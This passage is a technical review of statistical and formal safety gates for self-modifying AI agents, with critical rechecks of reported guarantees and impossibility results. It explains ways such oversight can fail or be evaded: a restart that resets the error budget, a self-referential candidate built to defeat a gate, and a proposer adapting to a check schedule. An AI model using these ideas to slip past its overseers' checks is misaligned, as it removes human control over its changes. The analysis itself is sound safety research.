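A restart can break the guarantee. Suppose the gate uses the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] with a 5% error budget and keeps the attempt count only in working memory. It tests the first three attempts at 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. If the program then restarts, the gate tests the next attempt at 2.5% instead of 0.25%. A gate that restarted before every attempt would test every edit at 2.5%. Over 40 independent useless edits, the chance of a false acceptance could reach 64%, even though no session exceeded the 5% error budget. The fault appears in the record as a second attempt numbered 1, but only if the old record survives the restart.

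Software teams use a similar procedure for changes that people write. A programmer submits a "pull request", and the change joins the main code only after it passes a set of checks. *Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* applies this practice to research agents that edit themselves. Each edit must pass a statistical test on protected data, stay within a limit on added capacity and pass a check of scientific validity. The system must also be able to reproduce its evidence and undo the change. In runs of 200 proposals, 6.1% of the edits that naive repeated testing accepted were harmful, against 0.008% for a gate with an error budget. The second figure is about one edit in 12,500, so it almost certainly comes from a large simulation rather than from working agents. In another experiment, the scientific check rejected harmful edits to a biomedical workflow that had passed mechanical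 or statistical checks.

### What rollback restores

A system can return to an earlier version of itself if it keeps a full copy of every version it has installed, in an archive much like that of Zhang and colleagues. Each copy must include everything an edit could have changed, such as memory, tools and settings. Restoring the old prompt does little good if the memory still contains lessons the system wrote while using the new one.

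Restoring a complete copy of the system from before an edit reverses the edit, but may not reverse its effects. Rollback doesn't recover files an agent deleted or recall messages it sent, and a later model trained on the faulty version's output keeps what it learned. Rollback doesn't restore the error budget either, because a false acceptance still counts even if the edit was in use for only an hour.

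Undoing one edit among many is harder. Suppose the agent has accepted ten edits and the third turns out to be harmful. Returning to the version before it also discards the seven later edits. Removing only the third creates a combination that the gate has never tested, and a later edit may rely on a tool that the third one added. In an emergency, the designers can restore the earlier version at once and then retest the later edits, which takes up to seven more confirmation attempts.

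### Two decisions on ImageNet-100

Wu and colleagues' revised paper illustrates this procedure with a two-round test of a classifier that sorts photographs from ImageNet-100, a set with 100 categories. They developed candidates on one part of the data, drew the confirmation images from a separate pool, and decided in advance to allow only two confirmation attempts. In each round, they trained three branches from the current classifier and put one forward. They drew the 25,000 confirmation images only after the candidate was final.

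The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, a gain of 11.9 points on the pool, and became the new incumbent. The gate rejected the second, which had 401 wins and 405 losses.

The second test was precise enough to show that the candidate's lead of 0.43 points on the development data did not carry over to the pool, where its gain was between about −0.24 and +0.21 points, with 95% confidence. Choosing the best of three branches by their development scores tends to produce leads of this kind. The first edit won four out of five decisive images, so about a hundred draws would usually have been enough to accept it.

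Confirming a checkpoint like this takes little compute compared with confirming a training procedure, because each version needs at most 25,000 predictions. The first version of the paper compared training settings on ImageNet-100, where confirming one proposal took 12 training runs of 120 epochs (passes through the data). The screening stage took about a seventh as much training, with 4 runs of 50 epochs.

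The run shows that a gate can carry out the whole procedure and can refuse an edit that looked good during development. But two decisions provide almost no evidence about the error rate. To confirm by experiment that at most 5% of runs contain a false acceptance, Wu and colleagues would need at least 59 complete runs without one.

The run doesn't show that the statistical threshold mattered either. Greedy acceptance on the same 25,000 draws would have led to the same two decisions, because the second candidate lost more often than it won. Greedy acceptance on the development data would have accepted both edits, so the benefit in this run came from using separate confirmation data.

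### Checking the first version's claims

Readers can check many reported guarantees using only the published numbers, and the first version of the same paper is a good example. It reported a certified gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100, which the revision reduces to 1.54 points over 30 pairs. Neither gain is anywhere near large enough to pass a Hoeffding test on the accuracy differences. Such a difference can lie anywhere between −100 and 100 points, a range of 200. With 30 pairs and an error probability δ of 0.1, the inequality subtracts

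200 × √( ln(1/0.1) / (2 × 30) ) ≈ 39 points.

The lower bound is then about −34 points for the measured gain of 5.51 points and about −38 for the gain of 1.54. The researchers would need about 1,500 pairs of training runs to certify the larger gain and about 19,400 to certify the smaller one.

Rescaling the differences doesn't solve this problem, because dividing them by 200 shrinks the gain as much as the deduction. Making the deduction much smaller relative to the gain requires a narrower range. The first version listed a lower bound of +0.03 on a gain of 2.35 points over 25 pairs for the CIFAR-10 edit whose certification the revision withdraws, which implies a deduction of 2.32 points. Maurer and Pontil's formula gives a deduction that small only if the range is no wider than about 8 points.

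Designers can narrow the range by clipping extreme differences. Clipping at 5 points in either direction, for instance, would reduce the deduction for 30 pairs to about 2 points. But the gate would then certify the average of the *clipped* differences, which can hide a severe loss.

Clipping probably explains the first version's result on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Over 19 pairs, new settings raised the average total reward by 513 points. The first version listed a lower bound of +0.04, which applies to rewards divided by 600. On that scale, a gain of 513 would be 0.86, but the detailed results give an average of 0.71, which would fit if every gain above 600 counted as 600. In the revision, the lower bounds on the raw rewards stay below zero, so Wu and colleagues no longer count this edit as certified.

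An edit that loses its certification may still have worked. On LunarLander, the new settings won all 19 times, by at least 165 points. For 19 wins and no losses, the exact binomial test gives a p-value of about one in 500,000. But this test supports a different claim, that the new settings win more often than they lose, and the researchers would have had to choose the test in advance.

Some problems are visible without any calculation. For one rejected edit on ImageNet-100, the first version lists an average effect of −4.03 points and a lower bound of −1.91. A lower bound can't be higher than the average it comes from, so either the two are on different scales or one is wrong.

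On CartPole, a simulated balancing task, the gate rejected all eight proposals, but it would have rejected any proposal. The incumbent already scored 493 out of a possible 500, so the largest possible gain was 0.013 on the gate's scale, while the gate's deduction for the first proposal was about 0.70. The rejections therefore don't support the first version's claim that the gate reliably blocks harmful edits. Three of the eight proposals also exactly repeated the settings and scores of earlier ones.

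In a test of optimisation settings, two comparisons with 80 seeds each have identical averages and standard deviations, yet the gate accepted one edit and rejected the other. The rejected edit's label appears again with 100 seeds, this time as an acceptance. Different test levels could explain the split decision at 80 seeds, and a second test planned in advance could explain the later acceptance. But adding 20 seeds after a failure would produce the same numbers, and only a plan written beforehand can distinguish these cases. The error probability in these tests was between 30% and 35%, which is very lenient.

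Wu and colleagues had incomplete records for one of their own runs. This older run of 40 rounds on ImageNet-100 shows accepted edits in rounds 6 and 21. Its description mentions 10 seeds, but a cost estimate assumes 12 pairs. They recalculated the bound for round 21 with each number, assuming a Hoeffding test and a total budget of 0.1, and it was negative both times. They add that the original run may have used another valid test. Settling the question would require the original paired results and a record of which version the system used next.

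### A safeguard outside the experiment

A paper can also report a guarantee alongside a result that doesn't test it. *The Darwin–Gödel Discovery Machine* describes a scientific discovery system unrelated to the coding agent with a similar name. Its inner loop modifies molecules and keeps those that score better. Its outer loop can edit the discovery process, subject to a statistical safeguard against harmful edits.

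In a small study of four starting molecules, the median predicted strength of binding to a target improved from −4.457 to −5.422 kcal/mol, where a lower number means stronger binding. All the molecules remained chemically valid. *The Darwin–Gödel Drug Discovery Machine (DGDM)*, an earlier preprint with the same figures, says they suggest that "bounded-risk, self-improving AI" can speed up drug discovery. But the improvement came from the inner loop, and the later paper leaves developing the outer loop to future work. The study therefore provides no evidence that the safeguard can stop a harmful edit. It is also too small to establish much about the inner loop. Even if all four starting molecules improved, the exact binomial test would give a p-value of 6%.

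### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

- What exactly did the gate certify: a checkpoint or a training procedure, and the raw score or a clipped one?
- What counts as one observation: a test problem or a complete training run?
- Are the gain and its lower bound in the same units, and is the bound below the gain?
- Does the bound survive recalculation from the range, the test level and the number of observations?
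- Did the designers record the candidate, the sample size and the test level before the first result?
- Do the levels of all attempts add up to no more than the error budget, including failed, interrupted and repeated attempts and those before a restart?
- Could the gate have accepted a good edit in this experiment? If not, its rejections are no evidence that it recognises bad ones.
- Was the gate switched on when the system produced the reported improvement, and did the system install the version that the gate had tested?

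## How much improvement a fixed error budget allows

A gate that rejects every edit never exceeds its error budget, so staying within the budget doesn't show that the system is improving. To guarantee that it stays within the budget, a gate needs evaluations and has to reject some good edits. Wu and colleagues measured both in simulations where they knew the true effect of every edit.

### What the guarantee cost in simulations

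One simulation uses a real numerical program that estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into intervals. An edit changes the number of intervals to one of seven settings between 8 and 64, and the score is the share of 36 test curves for which the error stays within a set tolerance. In each of 40 rounds, the proposer suggests moving one or two settings up or down. Greedy acceptance compares the current and edited versions on eight randomly drawn curves. The other gates use those eight as a screen, then run an e-process on up to 1,024 more draws. The table shows averages over 2,000 runs with a tolerance of 0.001. An edit is bad if it doesn't raise the score.

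| Gate | Runs with a bad edit | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% limit per test | none | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 5% limit for the whole run (SGM) | none | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | none | 47.2% | 0 |

Every greedy run that accepted a bad edit accepted at least one that lowered the score. Even so, greedy acceptance finished only 1.8 points behind the SGM, which used 8.9 times as many evaluations. Mistakes probably did little harm here because the proposer could suggest the better settings again. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, greedy acceptance made no mistakes and matched the SGM's final score with about a third of the evaluations. The per-test limit did as well as the whole-run limit in both settings and used fewer evaluations, so this simulation supports testing edits but not a whole-run budget.

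The loss of improvement was much greater in the synthetic simulation mentioned earlier. When the best edits gained 0.10, the SGM accepted 0.32 useful edits per run and the per-test gate accepted 1.30. The proposer offered about 18 useful edits per run, so the SGM missed more than 98% of them. Its total gain was 0.03 per run, against 0.12 for the per-test gate. Over 2,000 runs, the SGM accepted about 1,960 fewer useful edits than the per-test gate. It also reduced the number of runs with a bad edit from 79 to 3, but in 75 of the 76 runs where it avoided bad edits, those edits were useless rather than harmful.

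The whole-run budget was only part of the cause, because every test also stopped after 512 observations. The next table shows how the chance of accepting an edit with a gain of 0.10 falls as the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] tightens. The last column gives the highest chance that any valid test could achieve with 512 observations.

| Attempt | Test level | Chance with the gate's test | Highest possible chance |
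|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would miss fewer such edits, but by the tenth attempt even the best one would miss six out of seven. With about 2,100 observations instead of 512, it would accept nine out of ten. The budget causes this many misses only if the amount of evidence stays fixed while the levels fall.

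### Endless improvement with finite risk

A theoretical result turns this squeeze into an impossibility claim. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, considers a system that proposes edits forever, where each edit is either safe or unsafe. At step n, let f_n be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe edit and t_n the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens asks for two things together:

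- finite total risk: f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … is finite,
- unlimited acceptance: t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … grows without limit.

Without the second condition, the system would on average accept only a finite number of safe edits and then stop changing. A safe edit need not improve the system, so a gate could meet both conditions while accepting edits that achieve nothing.

The impossibility result concerns gates that work as classifiers. Such a gate takes some reading x from each edit and accepts the edit if x falls in a chosen region. Safe and unsafe edits can produce the same readings, so no region contains only safe ones. Let r(x) be the number of times more common a reading x is among safe edits than among unsafe ones. Then

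t = average, over unsafe edits, of r(x) if the gate accepts x and 0 if it doesn't.

If r(x) were never above 10, t could never exceed 10 × f, and a finite total for f would force a finite total for t. For two overlapping bell curves, r(x) has no maximum, but very large values are rare. Hölder's inequality then gives a slightly weaker bound,

t ≤ C × f^β,

where β is less than 1 and C depends on β and on how much the curves overlap. Now suppose the risk falls as a power of n, so that f_n is at most c/n^p with p above 1. The bound on t_n is then proportional to 1/n^(pβ). If β is close enough to 1, pβ is also above 1, and the sum of all the t_n is finite. Finite total risk has ruled out unlimited acceptance.

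The error-spending schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] falls in this way. If the two bell curves have the same width and their centres are one standard deviation apart, which Scrivens calls a separation of 1, the bound holds with β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. With a total risk of 0.05, an endless run would then accept at most about 1.1 safe edits on average, even if every proposal were safe.

### A million edits, 87 acceptances

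No system runs forever, so the limit for a finite run matters more in practice. For N proposals and a total risk of B, Scrivens shows that the best policy gives each proposal a risk of B/N. The largest expected number of acceptances is then N times the highest t available at that risk.

If a million edits share a total risk of 1 equally, each may have a risk of one in a million. With a separation of 1, where unsafe edits have an average reading of 0 and safe edits an average of 1, the cutoff has to be 4.75. A safe edit has about an 87 in a million chance of reaching that cutoff, so the gate accepts at most about 87 edits even if all of them are safe.

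A total risk of 1 is very lenient, because it allows one unsafe acceptance on average if all the proposals are unsafe. The last column therefore applies the same formula to the 5% budget used elsewhere.

| Proposed edits | Most acceptances, total risk 1 | Most acceptances, total risk 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 7.6 |

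Acceptances grow more slowly than any power of N. Going from a thousand edits to a million multiplies them by less than five.

Scrivens notes an exception to the endless case. If the risk falls so slowly that its total is only just finite, for example as 1/(n ln² n), the bound on t_n no longer has a finite sum for any β below 1. For the bell curves above, total acceptances grow without limit under this schedule, though very slowly, so both conditions hold. Finite risk and endless acceptance are therefore incompatible only under schedules that fall fast enough. In an appendix, Scrivens claims this incompatibility for every schedule with a finite total when the distributions change over time, but the bound there grows with N and so doesn't support the claim.

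### Judging an edit without running it

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion preprint, reports that 18 classifiers all failed the two conditions. The system being edited was a neural network with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. Edits changed the parameters at random, and about 19% of them left the robot safe. The classifiers ranged from logistic regression to a deep network that classified its training examples perfectly. In one test, that deep network still had a total risk of 52 and a total acceptance of 66, so it accepted unsafe edits nearly as readily as safe ones.

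These failures are weak evidence about the theorem. Most of the classifiers ran at a roughly constant error rate, which adds up to an infinite total, just as testing every edit at 5% does. The theorem concerns what happens when the designers make the gate stricter over time, which was not tested in these runs. The classifiers also had little information, because they classified an edit from the new parameters or summaries of them, without running the edited controller. On three other simulated robots, the measured separation was between 0.06 and 0.09. The experiments are better evidence that weights alone give little information about behaviour.

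### Verification as a way out

Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a verifier, which accepts an edit only if it can prove the edit is safe. Accepted edits then add nothing to the total risk, so the gate needn't become stricter over time. This is the old argument for proof over testing, but the proofs take much less computation than a Gödel machine's.

The method starts from a controller that has passed a full check on a fixed set of scenarios. Let m be its safety margin, the closest the robot came to any obstacle. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, which here means that changing the parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Any edit smaller than

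r = m / L

then moves the path by less than m, so the robot can't hit anything in those scenarios. The gate only has to measure the size of the edit. In the experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.6, so r was 0.0073. The gate accepted 500 edits out of 500 with no unsafe acceptance, and each decision took 0.01 milliseconds, against 410 for a simulation.

The comparison with the classifiers is unfair, however, because the verifier's edits were about 30 times smaller than theirs. The verifier accepted no edits of the size the classifiers faced. On the tiny edits, a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect record. The estimate of 500,000 acceptances from a million edits, which Scrivens compares with the classifier's 87, assumes that half of all edits are small enough to pass.

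Describing the contrast as one between classification and verification is also misleading, because a rule that accepts every edit smaller than r is a classifier too. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because it assumes that safe and unsafe edits overlap everywhere, whereas all small enough edits to a controller that is safe with some margin are safe. Knowledge about the system helps when it makes some edits provably harmless.

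The system can go further than one radius by moving to the edge of the verified region, running the full check again and starting a new region there. On a simulated robot arm, moving through ten regions this way raised the average reward by 4.3. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten regions and the reward stopped rising. One of the five runs with obstacles accepted 6 unsafe edits in 400 checks, which a valid Lipschitz constant would have made impossible.

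Scrivens estimated those constants by changing the parameters at random, recording the largest effect and multiplying it by a safety factor. For small networks, Scrivens also calculated constants that are provably large enough, but these are extremely conservative. With 17,408 parameters, the provable radius was more than 700 times smaller than the estimated one.

For language models, the experiments rely on estimates alone. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps. The gate accepted 79% of the steps by size and ran a full safety check of 10 adversarial prompts on the rest. Every check passed. When the check used 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 checks failed, and the final model didn't count as safe. Scrivens treats this as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety check, because the share of steps accepted by size hardly changed. But the gate was meant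 to keep the model safe by the chosen check, and with 50 prompts it didn't. The problem is probably that a tiny edit can change one answer and make the count of acceptable answers jump, which no Lipschitz constant can bound.

### What changes if the evidence can grow

For gates that do run the edited system, Wu and colleagues prove a limit of their own. Suppose the test levels add up to at most δ. Suppose also that no result of any test is more than C times as likely for the actual edit as for an edit with no effect. A test at level α_k accepts an edit with no effect with probability at most α_k, so it accepts the actual edit with probability at most C × α_k. Adding up the attempts gives

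expected number of acceptances ≤ C × δ.

The gate therefore accepts only finitely many edits, however many good ones the proposer finds. Because this bound is proportional to α_k itself rather than to a power of it, it also covers the slowly falling schedules that the Hölder argument doesn't. But it holds only if C is bounded, which isn't the case for bell curves.

The bound is too large to be useful as a forecast. For a test with at most 512 observations of +1 or −1, C is 2^512, and C × δ is a number with 153 digits. The exact binomial test gives a more concrete example of how acceptances end. On 40 problems, the best possible result is 40 wins, which has a p-value of about one in a trillion. Under δ/[k(k + 1)] with a 5% budget, the significance level falls below that p-value after about 234,000 attempts, after which the test can't accept any edit, even one that wins on all 40 problems.

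Both limits apply only when the information the gate gets about each edit is capped, so a gate that runs more test problems can exceed them. In the running example, an edit raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. About 19 shared problems give a separation of 1 between that edit and a useless one. The separation grows with the square root of the number of problems, so about 700 problems give a separation of 6. By the formula behind the figure of 87, a gate that tested a million such edits at that separation, with a total risk of 1, would accept about 900,000 of them.

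The extra evidence grows slowly. By the sample-size formula for a Hoeffding test, an edit with a gain of 0.05 needs the following number of paired problems for 90% power, with a 5% budget and the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)]:

| Attempt | Test level | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 9,500 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 20,100 |
| 10,000th | 0.0000000005 | 30,200 |

The 10,000th test needs about three times as many pairs as the first, although its significance level is 50 million times stricter. If good edits with a steady gain kept coming and the designers could run slightly larger tests each time, the agent could keep improving under a fixed lifetime error budget. Still, 10,000 such tests would take about 280 million pairs in total.

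### Smaller gains cost far more than stricter levels

A steady gain can't continue for long when the score has a maximum. An agent with 60% accuracy has room for only eight gains of 5 points. If it is to improve more than eight times, some of the gains must be smaller, and the number of pairs a Hoeffding test needs grows with the inverse square of the gain.

Suppose each edit removes a tenth of the agent's remaining errors, and the gate accepts every edit. The table gives the number of pairs needed for 90% power under the same budget and schedule.

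| Attempt | Error rate before the edit | Gain | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40% | 4 points | 15,000 |
| 10th | 15% | 1.5 points | 150,000 |
| 20th | 5.4% | 0.54 points | 1.4 million |
| 40th | 0.66% | 0.066 points | 104 million |

Most of this increase comes from the smaller gain, which multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 3,700. The stricter error level only roughly doubles it. At the first attempt's level of 2.5%, the 40th edit would still need 55 million pairs. Relaxing the error budget late in a run would therefore save much less money than designers might expect.

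A better test can further reduce the number of problems needed. If the 40th edit repairs some tasks and breaks none, it passes the exact binomial test with 16 repairs, and about 32,000 problems would usually be enough to find them. The number of problems needed then grows in proportion to 1/gain instead of 1/gain². But few edits repair tasks without breaking others, as seen in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, and when an edit breaks almost as many tasks as it repairs, the number needed is again proportional to 1/gain².

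### A ceiling that comes from the validation rule

Some gates stop accepting edits before the required evidence becomes impractical to collect. The first validation rule of Cai and colleagues always deducts the full tolerance for changes on solved tasks, even if the edit does no damage. As the agent improves, it has fewer failures left to repair, and beyond a certain score even repairing all of them wouldn't be enough for an edit to pass.

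They express this as a ceiling. Let J be the incumbent's average score, Z its failure rate, δ the tolerance and ε the combined allowance for errors in the estimates. The rule can accept an edit only if

J < 1 − (1 − Z) × δ − ε.

When every answer is right or wrong, J equals 1 − Z. With a tolerance of 0.02 and perfect estimates, the ceiling is an accuracy of about 98%. An allowance of 0.03 for estimation error lowers it to about 95%. An agent above the ceiling may still be able to improve, but this rule can't confirm it. With a tolerance of 0.50, the value used in the experiment on data-science problems, the ceiling would be 67% at best.

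Cai and colleagues' second rule, which deducts only measured losses, can allow improvement beyond the ceiling. In an example they construct, the incumbent is already at or above the ceiling, and the rule accepts a candidate that breaks nothing and closes half of the remaining gap.

The number of runs needed to do so rises quickly as the gap u = 1 − J shrinks. Under their guarantee for this example, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task can each grow roughly as 1/u², so the total number of runs can grow as 1/u⁴. At that rate, halving the gap multiplies the runs by 16. Other procedures may need far fewer runs, but none can avoid the increase entirely. For any procedure that accepts a useless or harmful candidate at most one time in eight and a good one at least half the time, Cai and colleagues find a case that takes at least Z/(10u) runs of the candidate on average. With a failure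 rate Z of 0.1 and a gap of 0.001, this lower bound is only 10 runs. It shows that the number of runs must grow as the gap shrinks, but it isn't a realistic estimate of how many are needed.

### What no algorithm can decide

The limits described so far come from noise and shrink as the evidence grows. Computability theory sets other limits that would remain even if every measurement were exact. Moser and colleagues prove that no fully general gate is always right by constructing, for any given gate, a candidate that it judges wrongly.

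Suppose the score is 1 if a program succeeds at a single task and 0 if it fails or runs forever, and the incumbent fails. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and carries out these steps:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace the incumbent with the candidate itself.
2. If the gate accepts, it fails the task.
3. If the gate rejects, it succeeds.

If the gate accepts this candidate, it accepts a program that is no better, and if it rejects the candidate, it rejects an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

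Several obvious repairs fail. Random choices don't help a gate that must always finish and be right at least two thirds of the time on every proposal. A computer could work through all of that gate's possible coin flips and take the majority decision, and the result would be the perfect gate that the proof rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from its decisions. Asking only for *some* improvement from a list of proposals also fails, because the proposer can build the list around the search procedure. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

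None of this contradicts the statistical guarantees, which limit how often a gate accepts a bad edit but not how often it misses a good one. A proof-based gate also guards against bad edits without limiting missed improvements, and Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many of them.

The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this kind of argument from improvement to safety. It describes a trilemma in which no algorithm can check the safety of every sufficiently general system while being infallible (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe one) and fast.

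The argument assumes that the system can run any program, that safety concerns what the system does rather than how its code is written, and that the verifier has to cover all possible inputs or all possible finite machines. For unlimited inputs, the obstacle is that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute (Rice's theorem). Considering only finite machines doesn't remove the obstacle, because no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in *every* finite structure (Trakhtenbrot's theorem). An algorithm can in principle settle the question for one particular finite machine, but it may take far too long.

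Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem again to self-modification. No algorithm can tell for every system whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next edit. The preprint concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but the theorem doesn't imply this. A gate could accept only edits that come with a proof of safety, and the system would keep changing and stay safe as long as the proofs were sound. The gate would be incomplete because it would reject many safe edits, but the trilemma already requires a sacrifice of that sort.

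### Time limits, and what they hide

Real gates avoid the self-reference problem by limiting every candidate to T steps and counting an unfinished task as a failure. The candidate that defeated the general gate now scores zero because it has to run the gate before it can act. Running the gate takes more than T steps, since the gate simulates candidates for up to T steps each.

Such a gate can always be right only about the time-limited score, and Moser and colleagues show how far that score can differ from the true one. Suppose an agent can solve all 40 of its tasks, but none within the time limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 40. The first edit lets the agent finish one task in time but makes it fail another, so the measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 39. After 20 such edits, both scores are 20, so the agent has lost half of its abilities even though the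 gate was right about the measured score every time.

This doesn't require noise, deception or a candidate with information about the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for routine decisions and periodically rerunning the tests with a longer one, which would reveal the slow successes that the agent has lost. They leave open how much the true score could fall between these checks if the proposer adapts to the schedule.
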